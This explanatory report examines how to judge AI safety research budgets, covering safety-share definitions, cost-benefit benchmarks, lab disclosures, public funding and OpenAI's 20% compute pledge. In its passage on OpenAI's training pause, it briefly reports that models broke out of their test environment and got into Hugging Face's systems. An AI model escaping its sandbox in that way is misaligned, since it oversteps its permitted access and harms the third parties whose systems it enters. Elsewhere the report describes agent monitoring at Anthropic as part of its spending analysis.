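# How to judge whether AI safety research spending is adequate

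## What it means for a safety budget to be adequate

AI safety research is work meant to find out how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes studying why a model deceives its users, designing tests that reveal dangerous abilities, and looking for ways to keep a very capable system under human control. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, do some of this work themselves, and universities, charities and governments pay for more. People disagree about whether the total is enough. To argue either way they need a benchmark, meaning a standard against which to judge a budget adequate or not. (In AI the word more often means a test of a model's abilities, which is a different thing.)

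Whether a safety budget looks adequate can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year, half of it on research and development (R&D), and $300 million of that R&D money goes to safety research. If its rivals each put 2% of their R&D into safety, this lab looks generous at 6%. Now suppose that without any safety research, the lab's models would have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected damage (the probability of the harm multiplied by its cost) would be $10 billion a year, and $300 million looks tiny next to that. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but neither yet shows whether $300 million is the right amount.

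### A share of what?

Most public claims about safety budgets give a safety share, which is safety spending divided by some stated total. The share depends on what the speaker counts as safety and which total they use. The invented lab's budget shows how much these choices can change the result. Its $5 billion of R&D consists of $4 billion for compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models) and $1 billion for staff. Safety research accounts for $160 million of the compute spending and $140 million of the staff spending. Another $700 million of R&D spending goes to work that serves both safety and capability. Outside R&D, the lab spends $200 million on running filters and monitors.

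| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, $300 million | All spending, $10 billion | 3% |
| Compute for safety research, $160 million | R&D compute, $4 billion | 4% |
| Safety research plus filters and monitors, $500 million | All spending, $10 billion | 5% |
| Safety research, $300 million | R&D, $5 billion | 6% |
| Pay of safety researchers, $140 million | R&D pay, $1 billion | 14% |
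| Safety research plus work that serves both ends, $1 billion | R&D, $5 billion | 20% |

The highest figure is almost seven times the lowest, and a company could defend any of them publicly. The table omits the ratio that adds filters and monitors to the numerator and divides by R&D. Filters and monitors are outside the R&D budget, so that ratio would not be a share of it.

Real disclosures have the same problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that Anthropic called the estimate conservative. It excludes work that improves both capability and safety, and the separate compute behind Anthropic's safety classifiers,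 which are programs that screen for misuse. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a compute share is a poor guide to the whole effort, as it is for the invented lab, where safety gets 4% of the compute and 14% of the pay.

Compute is still worth measuring because outsiders can check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Payroll records would probably give a better picture of safety work, but an auditor would find it harder to establish what each researcher spent the year on.

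A safety budget's share of spending also depends on which spending it is compared with, and when. The research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to training models, so any safety budget would have been 2.4 times as large a share of training spending as of total expenses. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. A safety budget fixed at $300 million a year would have fallen from 3% of the company's total expenses in 2025 to under 1% of its annualized compute and infrastructure spending.

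### Where safety research ends

The numerator is harder to pin down than the denominator, because safety research has two neighbours that can pass for it.

Safeguard operations, the running of known protections such as monitoring models and blocking misuse, are a separate expense from research. Working out how to recognise a request for help with a bioweapon is research, while running the resulting filter on every conversation is operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an operations failure in which an existing filter was not running on the platforms where contractors chat with the models to supply human feedback. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, though it revised its February assessment of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low". More research would not have closed the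 gap, because the filter already existed. A lab can therefore have an ample research budget and still be unsafe because its operations fall short, and a lab that counts the cost of running filters as research overstates its research spending.

Safety research also overlaps with ordinary product reliability work, which aims for fewer wrong answers, fewer crashes, and software that does what the customer expected. A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether the lab would pay for the work even if its models could do no serious harm. Fixing a bug in a spreadsheet tool, for example, is reliability work because customers already give the lab a reason to do it.

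Training a model to follow instructions is hard to classify as either safety research or product development. A model that does what its user asks is less likely to do something dangerous that nobody asked for, but it is also a better product and more useful to a user with bad intentions. A lab's accounts do not separate these purposes, because one stage of training can serve several. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, teaches it to write code and solve science problems as well as to be honest and harmless. By the test above, routine instruction training is product development, because any lab with something to sell would do it. Studying why a model stops following instructions when it works unsupervised for days is a much better candidate for safety research, although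 customers would pay for some of that too.

Sorting spending by team does not work much better. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of its alignment team, describes a group that studies the risks of AI models and also develops the "ideal persona" for Claude as an assistant. Anyone counting staff by team would count the persona work as safety.

A definition based on what work is *meant* to do is weak because people can claim good intentions. Some recent proposals classify work by its effects instead. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want labs to publish audited breakdowns of their compute, and they count any compute with a positive effect on capability as capability, even if it also helps safety. In their example breakdown, R&D with minimal effect on capability, the category that would include strictly defined safety research, takes 4% of all compute. Westover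 and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise assign doubtful cases to capability. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify everything correctly, and would rather mislabel some harmless work than let capability research through under another name.

That preference makes sense for their purpose of slowing capability research, but it suits a judgement of adequacy less well. A lab whose best safety ideas came from mixed work would score close to zero, however much it had learned. The opposite rule would be worse, because a lab could raise its safety share by relabelling projects, and Dean and Larsen point out that such drift can happen without any intent to deceive. Giving both counts is more honest. For the invented lab, safety is 6% of R&D on the narrow count and 20% on the broad one, and a verdict that holds at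 only one end of that range is weak.

### Three kinds of benchmark

Once the lab has settled its safety spending figure, it still needs a standard to judge the figure against, and the available standards work in quite different ways.

A custom benchmark compares a safety budget with what others spend. This comparison group, called the reference class, might be rival labs, drug makers, aircraft makers or firms defending their computer networks. Custom benchmarks are popular because the numbers exist and are easy to understand. They are informative to the extent that the others face a similar problem and have had reason to spend the right amount. If every lab spends too little, a lab that matches the average does too.

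An outcome benchmark sets a required level of safety, and the adequate budget is whatever it costs to reach that level, whether that is 2% of R&D or 60%. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a version now popular in the AI industry. To deploy a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company halts development until it has addressed their concerns. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains similar recommendations, without the auditors' veto, for what the whole industry would have to do at different capability thresholds to keep catastrophic risks low.

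Westover opposes relying on such a rule at present, partly because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The cost of meeting an outcome benchmark is undefined unless somebody can tell when the lab has reached the required level. Without a way to tell, auditors under commercial pressure may accept whatever the lab has already spent. Westover also points out that a rule about deployment does not cover dangers that arise earlier, such as the theft of a lab's algorithms.

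A cost-benefit benchmark starts from the harm: keep adding to the budget until the next dollar no longer pays for itself. Write *s* for yearly spending on safety research, *p*(*s*) for the probability of disaster in a year at that level of spending, and *D* for the damage in dollars. The total burden is the money spent plus the expected damage that remains:

total cost = *s* + *p*(*s*) × *D*

This total is smallest at the level of spending where

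−*p*′(*s*) × *D* = 1

Here *p*′(*s*) is the change in the probability of disaster when the lab spends one more dollar. Research lowers the risk, so the change is negative, and the minus sign turns it into a positive number: the marginal return, or the reduction in risk bought by the next dollar. Multiplying by *D* converts that reduction into money. The 1 on the right is the dollar itself. While the left side is above 1 the budget is too small, and once it drops below 1 the budget is too large. If even the first dollar fails to earn itself back, the right budget is zero. With damage of $10 trillion, an extra $1 million is worth spending if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than one in ten million. (The yearly version is a simplification. Findings stay useful after the year in which the lab pays for them, so a full calculation would credit them with later years too.)

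The rule exposes what was wrong with setting $300 million against $10 billion of expected damage. The size of the damage does not determine the budget. What research can do about it matters just as much. Suppose that every additional *h* dollars of safety research halves the remaining risk. Starting from the invented lab's $10 billion of expected damage, the best budget is then

*s* = *h* × log₂(0.69 × $10 billion ÷ *h*)

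If halving the risk costs $40 million, the best budget is almost exactly the $300 million that the lab spends. If it costs $1 billion, the best budget is about $2.8 billion, far more than the lab spends. If it costs more than about $7 billion, the lab should spend nothing on safety research and look for another way to lower the risk, such as not building the model. The expected damage is the same in all of these cases. Of the three kinds of benchmark, only cost-benefit compares the benefit of the spending with its cost, and it requires estimates of the two quantities that people know least about, the probability of disaster and the effect of research on it.

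### Adequate for whom

So far *D* has meant the whole damage, whoever suffers it. A company setting its own budget has less to lose. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who have no say in the spending, which economists call an externality, and the company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If the invented lab is worth $500 billion, its owners can lose at most 5% of the $10 trillion. Using $500 billion in the formula instead of $10 trillion lowers the best level of spending. If each halving costs $40 million, the best amount for the owners is about $125 million, compared with $300 million for society. If each halving costs $1 billion, the owners do best to spend nothing, while the best amount for society is $2.8 billion.

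Competition also discourages labs from spending on safety. Money and chips that go to safety are not improving the next model, and a lab that falls behind may lose far more in sales than it moved between budgets. If it publishes what it learns, its rivals benefit without paying for the research. There is some evidence that labs see their own choices this way. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its compute and says it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on slowing down. The remark covers several measurements and is not a promise about the safety share, but it implies that Anthropic would act differently if its rivals slowed down too.

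Companies still have reasons to fund some safety work, because customers avoid a model that deletes their files, regulators can impose fines, and some executives care about the outcome for its own sake. The shortfall should be worst in research that protects the public without improving the product, which is also the research that counts under a narrow definition of safety spending.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by Jones that it would be worthwhile for society to spend at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a planner who weighed everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk entirely, even on the low estimates of risk held by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The paper concludes that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal". However,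 no one is offering to eliminate the risk entirely. Society may well be underinvesting on a huge scale, but showing that requires an estimate of how much the next dollar of research would reduce the risk.

Society also loses something when a lab moves resources into safety, so the best budget for society is not the largest possible one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this by giving the decision to a regulator, who minimizes the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities.

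When industry custom is the benchmark, the average safety spending across competing labs mostly shows what companies find adequate for themselves rather than for society. But where a regulator has forced an industry to spend more than its firms would have chosen, the industry's average partly reflects what society wanted.

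## What is spent on AI safety research in 2026

Nobody can give a total for AI safety research spending in 2026. The frontier labs, which probably spend the most, do not publish safety budgets in dollars. Governments and foundations announce amounts, but these often cover several years or include other things. The most informative company figure is a share of one lab's compute during one week in July.

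### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published its estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute. It also published measurements of how much of its AI research Claude does and how closely it oversees its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Wheatley reports that the release came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and that Anthropic explained its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements. Anthropic said it tracked compute to see where developers put their effort and how that changes over time, which is a different question from whether the safety budget is large enough.

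The denominator is the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D from 13 to 20 July, which excludes compute used to serve customers. If we assume, for illustration, that serving customers used half of the company's compute that week, safety research would have used 3% of the total.

One week is also a short sample. A frontier training run occupies a large block of chips for weeks or months, and when it ends, the safety share rises even if safety researchers change nothing. Suppose a lab assigns 100 chips to R&D, including 6 for safety work and 40 for a single training run. If the run ends and the lab uses those 40 chips to serve customers, safety work has 6 of the remaining 60, so its share rises from 6% to 10%. The one-week figure therefore depends on whether Anthropic was in the middle of a large run in mid-July. A series of figures would help more than a snapshot, and *Verified Compute Allocation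 Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report their compute use regularly and let outside auditors check it.

Anthropic left work that serves both safety and capability out of the 6%. Counting it could make a large difference, but IT之家's detailed account of the disclosure includes no estimate of its size.

Anthropic cautions that safety research needs less compute than training. A training run uses thousands of chips around the clock. Researchers testing whether a finished model lies under pressure may only need to run it some thousands of times, and then spend weeks on the results. Salaries make up more of the cost of that kind of work, so safety's share of Anthropic's research staff is probably above 6%.

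Press accounts of the disclosure disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to IT之家, safety research took about 12% of the compute Anthropic used for R&D carried out by AI itself. According to EconoTimes, 12% is the share of all AI R&D compute that went to AI-driven research of any kind. Under either reading, 12% is not Anthropic's overall safety share. The second reading fits better with a limit Anthropic discussed on the compute available to AI research agents, because such a limit would require measuring how much compute the agents use.

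Anthropic made these estimates itself and describes the measurements as prototypes. Comparing figures across labs would require a common method and independent checks. In September, Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor such metrics. Later figures may therefore be more reliable than July's.

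### From a share of compute to dollars

Converting the 6% into dollars requires knowing what Anthropic spends on R&D. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, contains its accounts. Press reports on the filing put R&D expense at $9.74 billion for the first half of the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) also gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the same six months. None of these figures separates out safety research. US accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D expense, but not to break it down by purpose.

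The simplest calculation takes 6% of the R&D expense:

0.06 × $9.74 billion ≈ $0.58 billion

That would be 3.6% of the half-year's revenue. This figure illustrates scale but is not a measurement, for three reasons. The 6% is a share of compute, while R&D expense also includes salaries and other costs. The week Anthropic measured fell in the second half of the year, after the period the expense covers. The 6% also uses the narrow count, which excludes mixed work.

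Correcting for salaries would probably raise the figure. Suppose that compute made up 80% of Anthropic's R&D expense and that safety took 14% of the remainder, the proportions of the invented lab in the previous section. Safety research would then have cost

$9.74 billion × (0.80 × 0.06 + 0.20 × 0.14) ≈ $0.74 billion

If mixed work also counted and brought the total to 20% of R&D, as it did for the invented lab, the half-year figure would be about $1.9 billion. The $0.58 billion estimate would be too high if the July share was unusually high or if safety research took less than 6% of non-compute spending. The published data do not rule out any of these possibilities.

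Doubling the half-year amount to get a figure for 2026 would add another error, because Anthropic's spending is growing quickly. Its compute and infrastructure expense averaged about $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half, and Josh You's estimate for the third quarter was close to $10 billion. If safety research kept its share of a budget growing at a similar rate, spending on it would be far higher in the second half than in the first. If Anthropic could not hire safety researchers as fast as it rented chips, safety research would get a smaller share of the budget, even though spending on it would still rise.

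The filing also states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This legally allows its directors to spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, but doesn't specify how much.

### OpenAI's 20%

In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute. This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute for research on controlling very capable AI.

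Monitoring raises OpenAI's total compute bill by 0.2 × *f*, where *f* is the fraction of the company's compute that goes to monitored work. The bill rises by 2% if the system covers a tenth of the work and by 10% if it covers half. If the system covered everything, monitoring would make up about 17% of the new total (0.2 ÷ 1.2), which includes the monitoring itself.

The 20% goes to running the monitoring system, so it counts as safeguard operations. It and Anthropic's 6% measure different things as shares of different totals, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that OpenAI cares three times as much about safety.

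Anthropic also monitors its agents and has disclosed the scale of that monitoring, but not its cost. Its real-time system checks actions before agents take them and can block them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reviews agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to human reviewers. Because so few cases reach a person, the running cost is probably mostly compute, as it is at OpenAI.

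OpenAI also delayed training for safety reasons that summer, which a safety budget would not show. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. One reason was that models had broken out of their test environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Another was that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own safety framework. As of 19 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

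Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so for a company in a race, the delay may have cost more than a good deal of research. The cost is hard to estimate, though, because OpenAI kept using its chips for smaller training jobs and evaluations, and some of what the staff did during the pause would count as safety research under most definitions. A benchmark based only on research budgets would not count the pause itself.

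### What the other labs disclose

As far as is publicly known, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX's xAI and the leading Chinese labs have not published a safety share comparable to Anthropic's. Alphabet's R&D expense includes search and phones as well as Google DeepMind, Meta's includes headsets and social networks, and SpaceX also builds rockets. Even if one of these companies disclosed its safety budget, it would be hard to calculate what share of its AI research that represents. The same difficulty applies to Chinese labs that are divisions of large companies such as Alibaba, though other Chinese labs are start-ups.

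A lab that publishes no budget may still do a lot of safety research. Google DeepMind does not report what share of its spending goes to safety, but the share is clearly not zero. One count of safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019 found Google DeepMind researchers on 107 of them, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. The count favours large organizations whose staff collaborate widely, because a single co-author is enough for a paper to be included. It also misses much of Anthropic's research, which the company publishes on its own website instead.

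### Governments and foundations

Public bodies and charities report their funding in money, but the figures are harder to compare than they look. Most are launch funding or multi-year commitments, and few are budgets for 2026.

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government funded with an initial £100 million in 2023. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and it also conducts and funds research. Repeating an established test on each new model is closer to operating safeguards than to research, so counting the institute's whole budget would overstate its research spending. Its Alignment Project is more clearly research spending, because it funds research on keeping AI systems under control. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

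In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2024 budget for the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The center works on standards and tests models for national security risks, so it is again unclear how much of its money is for research. Even the full $10 million is small compared with Anthropic's safety research, which would cost that much about every three days at the rate in the illustration above.

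Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has long been the largest charitable funder in the field. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over the following months. That figure covers only one call for proposals, and the foundation also makes other AI grants for research, policy work and training. The conference papers give a rough idea of its position among funders. Of the safety papers, 120 acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy, while 10 acknowledge the next most frequently named funder, the Long-Term Future Fund.

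The largest sum by far comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to technical work on what it calls AI resilience. It set no fixed timetable and did not say how it would divide the money. If half went to AI resilience over ten years, that would be $1.25 billion a year, more than all the other public and charitable sums mentioned here combined. If a twentieth did, it would be $125 million a year. AI resilience is also broader than safety research, since it can include protecting hospitals or computer networks from other people's use of AI.

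Adding these sums together would count some money twice. A company's contribution to the Alignment Project is part of both the company's spending and the project's fund, and a university that wins a grant may report it again as its own research spending. The total would also combine an annual budget with a one-off call for proposals and a pledge with no end date.

### People

Counting people avoids some of the trouble with budgets. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's size for several years, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy. He listed organizations and estimated how many people at each worked on safety, so the count depends on which organizations he included. The estimate is also more than a year old, and the field has been growing fast.

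Estimating spending from a headcount requires a cost per person. If each of the 600 technical workers cost $300,000 a year in pay and compute, the total would be $180 million a year. At $1 million each, it would be $600 million. Even $1 million could well be too low for researchers at a frontier lab, who can use large numbers of chips.

The list of organizations also leaves out most of the people who write safety papers. Of the 954 safety papers in the 2026 conference count whose full text was available, only 150, or about 16%, had a link to a safety organization or funder on the count's list. In 2019, five out of nine did. The real figure for 2026 is higher than 16%, because the search covered only author affiliations on the first page and the start of the acknowledgements. Even so, most of the growth seems to come from researchers outside the dedicated organizations, such as university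 scientists whose salaries aren't counted in any AI safety budget, so any total based on the known safety funders will leave them out.

### The share of conference papers

The same count gives the longest consistent series on how much attention researchers give to safety. It covers all 55,794 papers that the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes by its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

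| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share of papers on safety grew about 25-fold, with the sharpest jump between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS papers. This probably does not distort the 2026 share much, because the three conferences have had similar shares, but the year's number of safety papers will end up well above 999.

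Classifier mistakes probably explain only a small part of the rise. In 2019 the model labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so even if all nine were mistakes, it mislabelled only about one ordinary paper in 300. At that rate it would have made about 40 such mistakes in 2026, when it labelled 999 papers as safety. The error rate may have risen since 2019, because words like "alignment" now appear in many papers about making products work better, but it would have had to rise enormously to explain the whole trend.

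A more serious problem is that titles and abstracts show how researchers present their work. As safety became more fashionable and better funded over these years, some researchers will have started to label work as safety that they would once have called something else. The classifier cannot distinguish this relabelling from a real change in what people study.

Safety's share also depends on what counts as safety. The largest group, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Alignment training, which tries to shape how a model behaves, comes second with 457, and some of it is close to the instruction training that any lab would pay for to improve its product. Without alignment training, safety's share over the whole period falls from 4.2% to 3.4%. Several topics more closely tied to fears of losing control of AI are rare at these conferences, with 34 papers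 on scheming and deception and 9 on control, which means methods for keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Much work of that kind appears in reports and blog posts, which the count does not cover.

The 8.3% figure is safety's share of papers, not its share of research money. A paper that needed one student and a few rented chips counts the same as one that cost millions. Frontier labs also keep much of their most expensive capability research secret, and a huge training run may lead to no conference paper. This unpublished spending is mostly on capabilities, so safety's share of the money is probably smaller than its share of the papers. The trend is better evidence than the 8.3% figure. At least among conference papers, safety research has grown much faster than machine learning research as a whole.

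### The figures by payer

The rows below count different things over different periods, so they have no meaningful total.

| Payer | Amount | Date | What it counts | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% of AI R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Safety research, without mixed-purpose work or classifiers | Company's own estimate for one week |
| Anthropic | About $0.58 billion | First half of 2026 | 6% of all R&D expense | Illustration only |
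| OpenAI | About 20% on top of the compute cost of monitored work | August 2026 | Safeguard operations | Company's own figure; amount of monitored work unknown |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Chinese labs | No comparable figure known | 2026 | – | – |
| UK government, for what became the AI Security Institute | £100 million | 2023 | Initial funding for all the taskforce's work | Firm as an announcement; not a 2026 budget |
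| UK government and partners, for the Alignment Project | £15 million | July 2025 | Research grants | Firm as the fund's size at launch |
| US Congress, for what became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | 2024 budget | Testing, standards and research | Firm as a ceiling; not a 2026 budget |
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million | February 2025 | One call for technical research proposals | Planned spending; leaves out other grants |
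| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | October 2025 | Health and AI resilience, with no fixed timetable | Pledge; the part for safety research is unknown |

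## A fixed share of AI research budgets

The simplest benchmark is whether a fixed percentage of what a lab or government spends on AI research goes to safety. Two numbers have been prominent since 2023. A group of well-known scientists called for one-third of AI R&D budgets to go to safety, and OpenAI promised to devote 20% of a particular stock of compute to it.

### The call for one-third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on ensuring AI safety and ethical use. Two dozen researchers published the paper in October 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety, and *Science* carried a later version in May 2024. The call got plenty of attention because Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey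 Hinton are pioneers of neural networks, but companies and funders are not obliged to follow it.

The list covers more than AI safety research. Some items, such as understanding how a model works inside and testing it for dangerous abilities, are safety research under almost any definition. But the list also includes reducing bias, reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect, and building tools to defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks and influence campaigns. A company could therefore reach one-third on the paper's terms while spending much less than that on making its own systems safe.

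A press release from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, left out "AI R&D" and described the call as one-third of companies' and funders' "budgets" (Scimex, *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*). For the invented lab, which has $5 billion of R&D in a total budget of $10 billion, this omission doubles the target from $1.67 billion to $3.33 billion.

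Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for spending more on safety. The stakes are high, only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and bigger models won't solve these problems by themselves. Because researchers have done comparatively little work on many of the problems, more of it may well make progress. These reasons support an increase, but not a third in particular rather than a tenth or a half. In the sentence that proposes a third, the authors cite a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine learning safety, and they give no calculation. They also concede that they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

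The closest thing to a rationale for the one-third share is a remark that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if the other two-thirds all went to capabilities research, safety would get half as much as capabilities. Their funding would be equal only if capabilities also got one-third and the rest went to something else, such as work that serves both purposes.

Hinton had already proposed equal funding. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted a tweet in which he said that AI development should continue but that people should "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe". A year later, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), he thought companies should devote 20 to 30% of their computing resources to studying how AI might evade human control, and saw none of them coming close to that. This may be a larger demand than one-third of research budgets, even though the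 percentage is lower. If half of a company's compute serves customers, 20 to 30% of all its compute is 40 to 60% of its research compute, and Hinton wanted it for a narrower purpose. He argued that people should run many experiments while AI is still slightly less intelligent than they are and they have a chance of staying in control. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't determine how much to spend either.

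International groups of scientists have repeated the one-third figure. The first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), a meeting of Chinese and Western researchers near Oxford in October 2023, asked leading developers to commit at least one-third of their AI R&D to safety, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The participants asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". Their request to developers mentions only safety, so it is stricter than the paper's. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* repeated "at least one third" in March 2024 for both developers and government funders. The AGORA database's summary of IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) lists emergency preparedness,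 safety assurance and independent verification, but mentions no spending share.

These statements are weaker confirmation than they may seem. At least six of the October 2023 signatories, including Bengio, also co-wrote the *Science* paper, so the same figure probably recurs because the same people were involved. The repetition shows that scientists from rival countries found a third acceptable, which has some diplomatic value, but it doesn't show that several groups independently worked out how much safety research the world needs.

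### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made its promise in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The 20% applies only to compute secured by July 2023, so it becomes a smaller share of the company's total as its compute grows, which is happening fast.

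Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by then could supply 100 units of compute a year, and its total compute doubled every year. The table compares two readings of the pledge with a promise of 20% of the company's total compute each year.

| Year | Total compute | Pledge read as 20 units a year | Pledge read as 5 units a year | 20% of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 |
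| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 40 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 80 |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 160 |
| All four | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 300 (20%) |

Safety's share falls by half every year and averages about 5% on the more generous reading, while on the other it averages just over 1%. Doubling may also be too cautious an assumption. If compute had quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's spending on it has recently, 20 units would be 0.3% of the fourth year's total.

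The pledge can also be read more favourably. "Secured" could include chips under contract but not yet delivered, since companies can sign such contracts years ahead. The 20% would then apply to a total that already included some of the company's future growth, so the pledge would provide more compute. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", and its headline described this as a fifth of the company's computing power.

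The team apparently did not know how to interpret the 20% promise. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said that OpenAI never specified how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, the company could have given the team very little for three years without technically breaking its promise.

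If the reports are right, the team got far less than it would have under any version of the pledge that spread the compute evenly. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It drew on the company's ordinary quarterly allocations, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between allocations. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute, without specifying which total that is a percentage of. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute".

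Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. None of the sources said that OpenAI had kept the promise, but they disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time. By then the pledge would be easy to meet, since the company in the example above would satisfy even the generous reading with 2.5% of its compute in the fourth year. But late delivery would be a poor substitute, because the team was meant to find methods of control before more capable systems arrived.

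### No legal minimum so far

No known law or voluntary accord set a minimum safety share as of early December 2026. The closest is a California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would let the state's emergency services office require large developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to "risk mitigation". The office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Developers would also have to publish monthly, independently verified reports of how they divide their compute. The bill, which the legislature has yet to consider, would also limit capability research.

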